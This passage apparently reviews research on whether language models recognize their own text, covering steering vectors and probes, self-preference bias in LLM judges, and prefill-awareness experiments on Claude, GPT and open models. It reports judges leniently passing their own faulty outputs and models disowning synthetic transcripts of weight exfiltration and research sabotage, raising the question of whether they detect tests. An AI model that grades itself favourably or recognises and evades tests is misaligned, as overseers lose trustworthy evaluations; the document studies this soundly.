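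Removing the vector from the text's own tokens comes closer to testing discrimination. This made the model less sure of the correct answer in 55.6% of single-text trials on SAD and 58.1% on the Quora answers, where no effect would give 50%. So the information the text tokens carry along this direction helps a little. Ackerman and Panickssery say that a vector built from a few hundred short texts was unlikely to capture everything about the model's style.

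They also did the reverse and added the vector to every token of the text, at every layer, but not to the token where the answer forms. The model then tended to say it had written the text, and to deny it when they subtracted the vector. In the paired test, "coloring" one text this way could change which of the two the model picked. The answer in that test is only a number, so the result can't come from a bias towards saying "yes" or "me". This shows that changing this direction at the text's tokens, where most probes read, can affect the model's judgment. However, the added vector was much stronger than anything that occurs naturally.

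### The text leans towards the vector before anyone asks

The most important result for probes is that the model's activations differ between self-written and human text even when it is only reading. Ackerman and Panickssery measured how closely the activations at each text token align with the self-recognition vectors. Alignment was strongest at layers 4 to 6, where it was higher for self-written text than for human text. This happened with the raw text alone, without any prompt or question about authorship, and in the base model too.

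The difference also appears in later layers. The vector from layer 16 aligns best with text tokens in the upper half of the network. Averaged over layers and tokens, its activation was higher on self-written text than on human text by 0.0054 on SAD and 0.0061 on the Quora answers, with both confidence intervals well above zero. The base model again showed the same difference.

This is a shift in the average activation, so it can move a linear probe's scores. The base model can't recognize its own writing, so the shift doesn't depend on recognition. It more likely reflects ordinary features of the text. The passages that activated the vector most were friendly and encouraging, such as advice about regaining control of one's life. Those at the other end were rude, argumentative or highly technical. A friendly passage written by a person would probably shift the activations in the same direction.

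A second step happens only in the chat model, and only when role markers are included. Around layers 14 to 16, at the token where the answer forms, activation along the vector becomes strongly correlated with the probability of claiming authorship, and it stays that way through the remaining layers. Ackerman and Panickssery found this on all their datasets. They interpret it as the early layers picking up features of the text and the middle layers turning them into a decision about whether the model wrote it. Removing the vector above layer 16 made no difference, so the decision seems complete by then.

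The base model fails the single-text test even though its activations already distinguish the two kinds of text. It doesn't turn that difference into an answer, perhaps simply because nobody has trained it to answer questions about itself. Ackerman and Panickssery instead take the failure as evidence that recognition requires experience with one's own output, which only post-training supplies.

Even in the chat model, how strongly a text activates the vector is weakly connected to whether the model claims it. On SAD, the model was more likely to claim its own texts if they activated the vector more, but the correlation was only 0.108, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. For a probe that reads the tokens of a text, though, only the activation matters, and it occurs whether or not a question about authorship follows. All the comparisons were with human text, so they don't show whether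 another chat model's answers would activate the vector just as much.

### Does the model judge by perplexity?

A model could in principle recognize its own writing without knowing anything about its style, by claiming whatever has low perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery checked this by correlating the perplexity of each text with the model's judgments in the paired test. These are the results against human text:

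| Dataset | Perplexity of own text relative to human text (median) | Pairs in which own text had lower perplexity | Correlation with the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.53 | 80% | 0.04 |
| XSUM | 0.91 | 54% | −0.01 |
| Dolly | 0.74 | 64% | 0.06 |
| SAD | 0.11 | 99% | −0.04 |

These correlations are all close to zero, but they would be clearly negative if low perplexity led the model to label a text as its own. The largest in any comparison, including those with other models' text, was positive, at 0.16. On SAD, a model that always chose the text with the lower perplexity as its own would have been right in 99% of pairs.

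The evidence from the summaries is weaker than it looks, because Ackerman and Panickssery may have computed perplexity without the article, although the model had the article when it made its judgments. On XSUM, Llama's own summaries had lower perplexity in only 54% of pairs. With similar BBC summaries, Ardoin and colleagues found that perplexity helped identify a Llama model's own text only when the article was in the context, and the 54% looks more like their result without the article. If Ackerman and Panickssery did leave it out, the correlations for the three summary datasets use the wrong perplexity. The SAD result is harder to explain away, because the difference in perplexity there is so large that the model could hardly have missed it if it had been judging by perplexity.

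Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, seem to find the opposite. Developers often have one model grade the answers of others, and such judges tend to overrate their own answers, which is called self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers by two models. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 points was the largest among the eight judges they tested.

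Wataoka and colleagues then sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models they could test favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four were about as likely to prefer another model's answer as their own. The researchers conclude that models prefer their own answers because the text is familiar to them.

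The two findings are compatible because a judge can rate predictable text highly without using predictability to recognize its own writing. However, the perplexity explanation of self-preference wasn't tested on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. And oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models that favored low-perplexity text, slightly underrated its own answers, even though they had lower perplexity for it than other models' answers. Favoring low-perplexity text is evidently not enough to produce self-preference.

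Later work also finds that perplexity explains only part of what judge models prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging, choose between answers that were sometimes in different languages. Its preferences correlated with differences in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. When perplexity was equal, the model still tended to favor English over Chinese.

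### Do judges favor text because they recognize it?

The rival explanation is that judges favor their own answers because they recognize them. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both exceeded 90% accuracy. Across differently trained versions, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognize them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, followed the same trend.

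In a further test, Panickssery and colleagues told the models who had written each summary, sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, and it made none for Llama 2 on either dataset. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't alone prove that recognition causes the preference.

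Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, brought the question to newer judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 and Llama 4. They used tasks that a program can check, so they knew when a judge was wrong. Let $O(J, G)$ be the share of failed criteria in model $G$'s output that judge $J$ marks as passed. Self-preference is then the ratio

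$$R = \frac{O(J, J)}{\text{average of } O(J, G) \text{ over models from other families}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the judge is no more lenient with itself. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Part of this is probably because a strong model's mistakes are hard for any judge to spot. But among outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was mostly between 7 and 15. Other judges had much lower ratios, and on medical conversations both Llama 4 models were harder on their own answers than on other models'.

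Pombal and colleagues could also compute perplexity for nine open-weight judges. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on the medical conversations and 0.94 on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas. So low perplexity doesn't account for all of the bias on code, although a judge's own outputs could still be more predictable than the others within that quarter. The estimates for the other quarters are too imprecise to help.

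They also asked these judges whether they had written each output:

| Benchmark | Ratio for own outputs the judge claimed | Ratio for own outputs it did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |

On code, the judges were lenient only towards outputs they claimed as their own. This fits with recognition driving the preference, but the preference could also lead judges to claim the code. If models claim whatever seems best to them, as Davidson and colleagues found, a judge that mistakes faulty code for good code will both pass it and claim it.

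Steering might separate these explanations. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) built vectors from a judge's biased and unbiased choices between summaries, using much the same method as for the self-recognition vector. Adding one of these vectors at layer 14 shifted the judge's self-preference. If adding the self-recognition vector to a text also made a judge rate it higher, that would be more direct evidence that recognition affects self-preference.

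### Newer models asked directly

Newer models do poorly when asked whether they wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged whether it had written each text in the full set. Since nine in ten texts came from other models, always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When they had to pick the author from a list of ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, no better than guessing.

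The errors were systematic. On the long texts, 97.7% of the guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, while GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never named themselves. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", and in another case that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet. The models often associated good writing with the best-known model families, which resembles the "best answer" pattern of 2024.

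These results don't necessarily contradict the ones for Llama-3-8B, because the scoring is different. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 8% after its own texts and 2% after all others always answers "No", so Bai and colleagues would count it as never recognizing itself. The same model would score 100% in Ackerman and Panickssery's single-text test, which compares the two probabilities. GPT-4 came close to this in 2024, when it could tell summaries apart but hardly ever claimed one. A newer model that refuses to claim its own text could therefore still have activations that differ as clearly as those of the Llama base model did. The contrast texts are also different. Bai and colleagues used only text by other chat models, and Llama-3-8B lost most of its ability in that comparison once length was equal.

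## Whether frontier models notice altered assistant turns

In self-recognition tests, researchers show a model a text and ask who wrote it. Safety researchers also insert text directly into the assistant's turn, where it looks like something the model has already said. They may do this to test whether a model would continue a harmful plan it had started, or to replace a suspicious answer from a model they don't trust. These methods rely on the model continuing as it would from its own words, which it may not do if it notices the insertion.

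In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how often models notice inserted or edited assistant text. They define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish such text from what it produced itself in the current conversation.

### Inserting an unwanted preference

If somebody writes "I want to take over the world because" in a model's turn and the model refuses to continue, it may be objecting to the content without noticing that the words aren't its own. Wang and colleagues therefore built their main test from harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, of which 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. GPT-5 also reworded each question seven times. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if the model chose the same option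 all seven times, so that inserted text could contradict a stable answer. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 346 and 673 for the other seven models.

The researchers inserted text at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its visible answer, or as a complete earlier answer. The reasoning text leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence. The text in the visible answer supported that option in about 25 words. After a complete earlier answer, the user asked for a final choice. Closed models such as Claude don't accept text in their hidden reasoning, so for them the researchers opened a thinking block in the visible answer, which only approximates inserting text into the reasoning itself.

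In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself in a separate session, where it was told to argue for the chosen option. The text was therefore self-generated but not on-policy. "Not me" is still the right answer because the model did not produce the text in this conversation, but the model can't reach that answer by recognizing another author.

Wang and colleagues measured two things. For detection, they let the model finish its answer and then asked whether any of its earlier text came from somebody else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. For resistance, GPT-5 judged whether the model's final choice departed from the inserted position, as when it returned to its usual answer. They summarized detection as balanced accuracy:

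$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of altered answers flagged} + \text{share of unaltered answers accepted}\right)$$

A model that always answers "me" scores 50%.

### Flagging an insertion and going against it

When the insertion opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted. It never flagged an unaltered answer. Its best result of the three was on altered reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, but it still missed about two thirds of those insertions. It resisted 48.6% of them.

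| Where the text went | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged far more, 89% of the altered reasoning and 66% of the altered openings, with a few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) flagged almost nothing, though they sometimes returned to their usual answers.

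Across all models, insertion locations and positions argued for, balanced accuracy and the resistance rate had a correlation of only 0.08, so models that notice more insertions don't generally resist more of them. But this correlation compares overall rates, and noticing and resisting can still be related within one model's answers. The figures for altered reasoning imply that Opus 4.5 both flagged and resisted about 24% of the insertions, compared with the 17% expected if flagging and resisting were independent.

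Resistance may help a model detect tampering, because the question about authorship comes last. By then the transcript may contain reasoning that favors one option and an answer that picks the other. In one case Opus wrote that its thinking had leaned towards saltwater but its answer was freshwater, and concluded that somebody had tampered with it.

At other times Opus treated the contradiction as a change of mind. It usually prefers a wildflower garden to a manicured lawn. After an inserted answer favoring the lawn, it switched to the wildflowers and explained that its first answer "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". When asked who wrote the inserted answer, it accepted the answer as its own. In about 40% of the 596 continuations in which Opus resisted the inserted position, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging that position.

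### Foreign style and foreign preferences

Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the insertions, keeping the arguments and the position, to separate the effect of style from that of preference. They also compared insertions that opposed the tested model's preference with ones that supported it. The table shows the effect of each change as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model flags 20% of insertions, its odds are 0.25, and an odds ratio of 4.73 raises the odds to 1.18, which is a 54% chance.

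| Model | Detection: another model's wording | Detection: opposing preference | Resistance: another model's wording | Resistance: opposing preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

For the Claude models, another model's wording mainly raises detection, and an opposing preference mainly raises resistance. The 1.60 for Opus falls to about 1.07 when the analysis allows for differences between questions. Gemini 3 Flash does not fit this pattern, since its detection changed with an opposing preference but not with another model's wording.

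The large ratios for resistance are partly a result of how resistance is measured. If the insertion argues for the model's usual answer, giving that answer counts as following the insertion, so resistance is bound to be rare. Wang and colleagues made a more informative comparison by including questions on which Opus had been less consistent. The firmer its preference had been, the more often Opus resisted, while its detection rate stayed about the same.

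The same result is clearer on questions with higher stakes. On 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and ordinary morality, Opus resisted 86.8% of the altered reasoning, but its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%. Essentially none of its continuations disowned the inserted text. When an inserted answer condemned waking a niece for school, Opus reversed it but still treated it as its own mistake, calling its first response absurd overthinking.

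The evidence that style drives detection is incomplete, because rewording may leave traces regardless of who does it. None of the four rewording models was among the eight tested, so no model saw its own text reworded by itself. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by showing each model five of its ordinary answers to imitate before it wrote the insertions. Opus then flagged 6% of the altered reasoning, down from 34%, and none of the altered openings or earlier turns, down from 35% and 9%. Sonnet's detection of altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. The same model had written both versions, so the original insertions were detected because of how far they departed from the model's usual answers.

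Some models that miss other insertions detect those written in a very different style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions in capital letters but 95.7% of those in "uwu" baby talk. Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged fewer than 8% even of the baby talk, although Wang and colleagues infer that models at chance only need a greater difference in style. These two models might be unable to notice the baby talk, or they might just be unlikely to answer "not me". Unusual wording also has a low probability under the model, so without token probabilities the experiments can't show whether models respond to the style or to the low probability.

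### How the question changes the result

Detection also depends on how the model is prompted. Opus 4.5 did worse in every condition when it was asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of an attack. It did better when it could reason first or was given a list of warning signs, and its balanced accuracy on earlier turns rose from near chance to about 70%. With the strongest prompting, it flagged 95% of the altered reasoning, so the 34% from the one-word test underestimates what it can do.

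A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. It also made Opus wrongly depart from its own unaltered earlier turn more often, with the rate rising from 1% to 12%.

When Opus reasoned before answering "not me", Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the evidence it cited. These are the most common cues, as a percentage of the cases Opus flagged:

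| Cue | Reasoning | Start of the answer | Earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual structure | 97.0 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| Wording or tone unlike its own | 25.3 | 76.6 | 68.5 |
| Claims to tastes or experiences it lacks | 7.7 | 57.2 | 43.5 |
| Contradiction within the conversation | 15.9 | 11.5 | 50.2 |

For altered reasoning, the unusual structure is almost always the visible tag that opens the thinking block, which Opus rarely produces for casual questions. So the condition with the highest detection partly tests whether Opus notices a side effect of the method. But Opus flagged only 6% of insertions that imitated its ordinary answers, even though the tag was still there, so the tag alone can't have been enough, at least in the one-word test. The tag may matter more when Opus has time to look for evidence, or Opus may cite it without having relied on it.

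### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Longer agent transcripts contain many more differences to notice. Six models worked on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and on everyday chats and harmless agent tasks generated by Petri, an automated auditing tool. Wang and colleagues then gave the transcripts back to the models and asked about authorship in four ways. This test does have a control, because each model also judged its own transcripts. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for three of the models.

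| Model and transcripts | Basic question | No mention of insertion | Reasoning first | Warning signs listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 80.0 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 76.7 |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 54.3 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-bench | 41.0 | 42.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |
| Opus 4.5, chats | 52.3 | 55.2 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Opus 4.6, chats | 49.8 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2, chats | 74.0 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 72.9 |

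Opus 4.5 is good at recognizing its own turns in coding transcripts but near chance in chats, while GPT-5.2 shows the reverse. This suggests that the models lack a general ability to recognize their own turns, since such an ability would probably carry over from coding to chat. Reasoning before answering helped Opus 4.5 on the preference questions but eliminated its advantage on SWE-bench.

Some models were more likely to identify a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that passed its test, identified the fix as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias can produce scores above chance even if a model can't recognize its own work. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks, other models solve 30%, and the model identifies only the successful attempts as its own. It correctly accepts 60% of its own attempts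 and rejects 70% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. A model that solved fewer tasks than the others would score below 50% by the same rule. In response to some questions, Opus 4.6 instead denied writing nearly all the attempts, including most of its own successful ones.

Software can also leave hidden text in a transcript. Wang and colleagues used Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which stores an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message. When they reloaded saved transcripts, Inspect could add this identifier to the end of the assistant's turn as a tag full of encoded characters. The transcript viewer hid the tag, but the model under test received it. Opus 4.5 cited the tag as a reason for answering "not me", saying it would not insert hidden tracking data into its responses.

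That verdict was correct, but it isn't evidence of whether Opus can recognize its own writing, because the same reasoning would have led Opus to disown its own messages if the same software had added tags to them. On the chat transcripts, Opus's reported attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without. The paper doesn't define this rate, but it is presumably the share of "not me" answers. On SWE-bench, the rate was lower with the tags (43%) than without them (51%), so the tags do not explain every result.

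### Misaligned transcripts without a control

Opus 4.5 denied writing inserted text far more often in a test of misaligned behavior than in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent copies model weights without permission, sabotages research or accesses data it shouldn't. Each tested model took over partway through the misconduct, wrote one continuation, and was then asked whether it had generated the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

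Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this figure lacks a control. To measure the false-positive rate, they would need transcripts in which Opus itself behaved this badly, which are hard to obtain. A model that denied writing anything incriminating would also flag most of the tested transcripts, but it would deny its own misconduct too.

Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 50% with the basic question on harmless versions of the same kind of agent task, where there was a control. This suggests that the misconduct, not the authorship, prompted its answers on the harmful versions. But it rarely disowned objectionable text on the high-stakes questions, which counts against that explanation. Perhaps a long record of harmful actions is easier to disown than a short bad answer.

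The uncertainty affects what we can conclude about alignment from the test. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of transcripts, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may be better at correcting course, but they may also be better at recognizing that somebody else wrote the earlier turns or that the situation is a test. Only an improved ability to correct course would be reassuring about a model that had started to misbehave by itself.

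### The same conversations for every model

Agent transcripts differ in length, tools and success, which makes models hard to compare, so Wang and colleagues made 2,772 items from 198 fixed conversations. In most items, they replaced one assistant turn with text from another source, usually one of six chat models. Fourteen models rated from 0 to 100 how likely the turn was to have a different source from the other assistant messages.

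Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76, Opus 4.5 at 0.75 and GPT-5.2 at 0.66. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, below chance, so they tended to rate the replaced turns as less suspicious than the original ones. They may have treated polished text as a sign that nothing was wrong. In one casual conversation about crime in Richmond, Virginia, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a formal list of resources a suspicion rating of 85 because the style had changed suddenly, while GPT-4o-mini, which had written the list, gave it 10.

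The tested models had not written the original conversations, so this experiment measures whether a model notices a turn that doesn't fit its surroundings, not whether it recognizes its own writing. The results also give little sign of self-recognition. Six of the models had written some of the replacement turns, and a model that recognized its own writing should have treated its own turns differently. But each model found replacements about equally hard to detect, whichever source they came from.

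A model can also notice that a turn doesn't fit without knowing what changed. When asked which sentences in the list about crime were foreign, Sonnet 4 named one, although all 13 were. Opus 4.6, the best detector, was among the worst at identifying foreign sentences. However, the scoring favors models that mark every sentence, because in most items the whole turn was foreign.

In a further test, the models simply continued the conversations, and fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation, a user was angry at a Holocaust denier, and the researchers had replaced an assistant turn with a passage about the software LangChain. Sonnet 4 rated this passage 100 when asked, but when it continued the conversation, it ignored the passage and went on comforting the user. Cetoli's word substitutions also drew almost no comments.

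Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned altered turns unprompted. In the example Wang and colleagues print, Opus 4.5 responds to an inserted confession of fraud by calling the statements "not things I would actually say". It is hard to tell whether the model is reporting an insertion or just rejecting the content.

### Newer models

Anthropic has since released more capable models, but their system cards have no heading on prefill awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has sections on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested or graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on self-recognition bias. Either document could include related results under other headings.

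Outside researchers may find the original test hard to repeat. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a partly written assistant turn. Researchers therefore can't give these models half-finished reasoning or answers to continue. They can still fabricate an earlier assistant turn, since the conversation then ends with a user message.

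### What the answers leave open about activations

Wang and colleagues studied only the models' written output, which they acknowledge can't identify the mechanism behind a verdict. DeepSeek V3 almost always answered "me", but its activations might still differ between inserted text and its own, as the Llama-3-8B base model's did between human text and its own.

An answer of "not me" from Opus is just as ambiguous. The model may have detected something unusual while processing the inserted tokens, or it may judge authorship only when asked, by checking the earlier text for tags, contradictions and unfamiliar phrases. In the second case, a probe on the activations at the inserted tokens might detect their style but no judgement of authorship.

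The experiment with imitated answers could help separate these possibilities. It provides pairs of insertions by the same model in favor of the same option, one in a style that the model often flags and one in a style that it almost never flags. If a probe's scores on both insertions differed equally from its scores on unaltered answers, the probe would be responding to something that does not affect the model's verdict. Using a probe requires access to activations, and the three open-weight models in the main test flagged too few ordinary insertions to be useful. Asvin G. and Lindsey had such access when they put a similar question to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, after telling it that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response.

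## How a model decides that its answer was prefilled

When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reports whether researchers wrote the beginning of its answer, it compares the answer with information stored at the tokens of the user's question. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this by swapping the stored information after the answer was complete. The model's report changed, even though the activations on the answer stayed the same.

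### Settling on a topic

The experiment uses eight pairs of prompts, each about a different domain, such as food or sport. One prompt in each pair leaves the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), and the other names it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). To make each prefill, the researchers had the model answer the prompt that names the topic, at temperature 0, and kept the first few tokens, such as "Haggis is". The model generated the prefill itself, but the prefill is on-policy only after the prompt that names the topic.

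When asked to think of a food, the chat model tends to pick the same one each time. In 50 answers to each open prompt, it named fewer different topics than the base model in all eight domains, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey call the spread over topics semantic entropy. If 40 of the 50 answers were about pizza and 10 about sushi, the semantic entropy would be 0.50 nats, compared with 2.30 nats if the answers were split equally among ten foods.

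They conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token. The counts alone can't establish the timing, because a model could open with a neutral phrase and settle on pizza only when it has to name a food. The commitment also can't be complete. The activations on the question are the same in all 50 runs, so they may strongly favor pizza but can't determine which runs end up with sushi.

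A prefill on another topic makes the chat model less certain. After "Haggis is", its mean entropy over tokens 6 to 300 was higher with the open prompt than with the haggis prompt, and the result was the same in the other seven domains. (Asvin G. and Lindsey state the reverse in one sentence of their main text, but report higher entropy in the abstract, the discussion and the figure caption.) In the base model, entropy was lower with the open prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrows the many possible answers to an open question, but this explanation is incomplete because the same prefill followed both prompts.

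The paper attributes the chat model's extra uncertainty to the conflict between the prefill and the topic the model had settled on. The wording could also be responsible, because "Haggis is" is an abrupt reply to someone who asked for a choice. Testing an equally abrupt prefill that names the model's favorite food, such as "Pizza is", would show how much of the increase comes from the topic.

### Exchanging the stored question

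To obtain a verdict, Asvin G. and Lindsey used a system prompt that told the model to answer the question, look for signs of prefilling such as an abrupt change of style, and end with "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED". While the model writes this analysis, it reads the question through the KV cache. At one attention head, the token at position $i$ receives

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in Q} w_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in R} w_{ij} v_j$$

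Here $Q$ contains the positions of the user's question, and $R$ contains all other positions up to $i$, including the answer. The value $v_j$ and the key used to compute the weight $w_{ij}$ come from the cache. The exchange replaces the keys and values at the positions in $Q$ with those that the model computed for the other prompt in the pair. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every entry has a counterpart at the same position. The entries for the answer stay unchanged.

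Replacing the open prompt's entries with those of the haggis prompt has opposite effects, depending on what the answer contains:

| Beginning of the answer | Verdict before the exchange | Verdict after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice, such as pizza | Not prefilled | Prefilled, in 8 of 8 domains for at least one starting point |
| Inserted text, "Haggis is" | Prefilled, with probability 0.56 to 0.99 in five domains | Probability below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth |

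The exchange makes the model wrongly report a prefill when it creates a mismatch between question and answer, and miss a real prefill when it removes a mismatch, so disruption alone doesn't explain its effect.

The 8 out of 8 result allows a different starting point for each domain, so it overstates how reliably any single starting point works. When the exchange began at the first generated token, it caused a false alarm in only five domains. With that early start, the model may have drifted towards haggis while it was still writing, which would have removed the mismatch. For the opposite test, the researchers chose the five domains in which the model reliably detected prefills of 4 to 15 tokens. It was apparently less reliable on historical figures, philosophers and inventions, even though it had been told that a prefill was as likely as not.

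### A verdict computed on demand

The exchange also changes the verdict when it begins only as the model starts to analyze its answer. By then, the model has computed all the activations on the answer, so only the tokens of the analysis and the verdict can read the new entries. If the model had already marked its answer as prefilled and simply reported this mark, the exchange could not have changed the verdict.

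This timing also shows that surprise at the answer is neither sufficient nor necessary for the model to report a prefill. When "Haggis is" follows the open prompt, any surprise that the model registered at those tokens remains in their cached entries after the exchange, yet the model stops reporting a prefill. In the opposite case, the model reports a prefill for an answer that it sampled itself, which should have been about as surprising as its own predictions implied.

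Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the information from the question travels along the surprise and entropy directions that they had found earlier. At each layer, they computed the attention output with the original entries, $o$, and with the exchanged ones, $o'$. They then split the difference into two parts:

$$o' - o = P(o' - o) + (I - P)(o' - o)$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part that lies in the space spanned by the surprise and entropy centroids, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. Adding only the surprise and entropy part did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect.

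The centroids span at most a few hundred of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so the surprise and entropy part may have been too small to have much effect in any case. The more informative result is that leaving this part out did not weaken the effect. Later layers could still convert the information into something like surprise, because the split applies only to what attention reads from the question.

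A probe on the answer's tokens therefore may not find a judgement that the answer was prefilled. The model can form that judgement later, when it analyzes the answer, and in ordinary use it may never do so because nobody asks. In Llama-3-8B, too, the link between activations and claims of authorship became strong only at the token where the model formed its answer about authorship.

The exchange doesn't rule out that the model forms a provisional judgement at the answer's tokens and overrules it during the analysis. Training a probe on the activations at those tokens, with surprise and wording held equal, would test this directly.

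### A stored intention or just the question?

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the entries at the user's tokens as the model's stored intention, meaning the topic it was about to discuss. But the entries they inserted came from a prompt that contains the word "haggis", so both effects of the exchange could arise because the model checks whether the answer fits the request. An essay on pizza is a strange reply to a request about haggis, and a reader can notice this without knowing what the writer intended to say. "Haggis is" would be a natural way to begin the reply.

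The model's original detections are harder to explain this way, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". The model may have detected that prefill from its abrupt opening. In a transcript without a prefill, the model begins its answer to an open question by announcing its choice ("The concept I've chosen to explain is"). A better test of intention would exchange entries between two open prompts that name no topic but usually lead the model to different ones.

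The model's written reasons are weak evidence of how it reaches its verdict. In a transcript with a prefill about the color blue, the model writes that its first sentence "seems a bit more poetic than my usual tone", but the system prompt had suggested looking for this kind of sign. The reasons could also affect the verdict, because the model writes them first. If the exchange changes the reasons, the verdict may simply follow from them.

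### Making Claude accept an inserted word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey changes the activations more directly. Lindsey gives a Claude model an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks which word comes to mind. Lindsey then prefills the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asks in the next message whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude models usually call it an accident.

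Lindsey then tried to make the model accept the word by adding a representation of it to the activations on the sentence. To obtain the vector for a word $c$, he recorded the activations just before the reply to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average over 100 other words:

$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} a_b, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_c$$

The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 16. When "bread" was added to the sentence before the inserted word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it sometimes invented a reason.

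The experiment used 50 random combinations of sentence and word. Claude Sonnet 4 judged how often the model disowned the word, which Lindsey calls the apology rate. Three controls make the result more convincing:

- Adding a different, randomly chosen concept did not have the same effect, so the concept had to match the inserted word.
- Adding the matching concept only to the later question, after the inserted word, did not produce a similar drop in apologies.
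- Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the added vector had not simply overwritten it.

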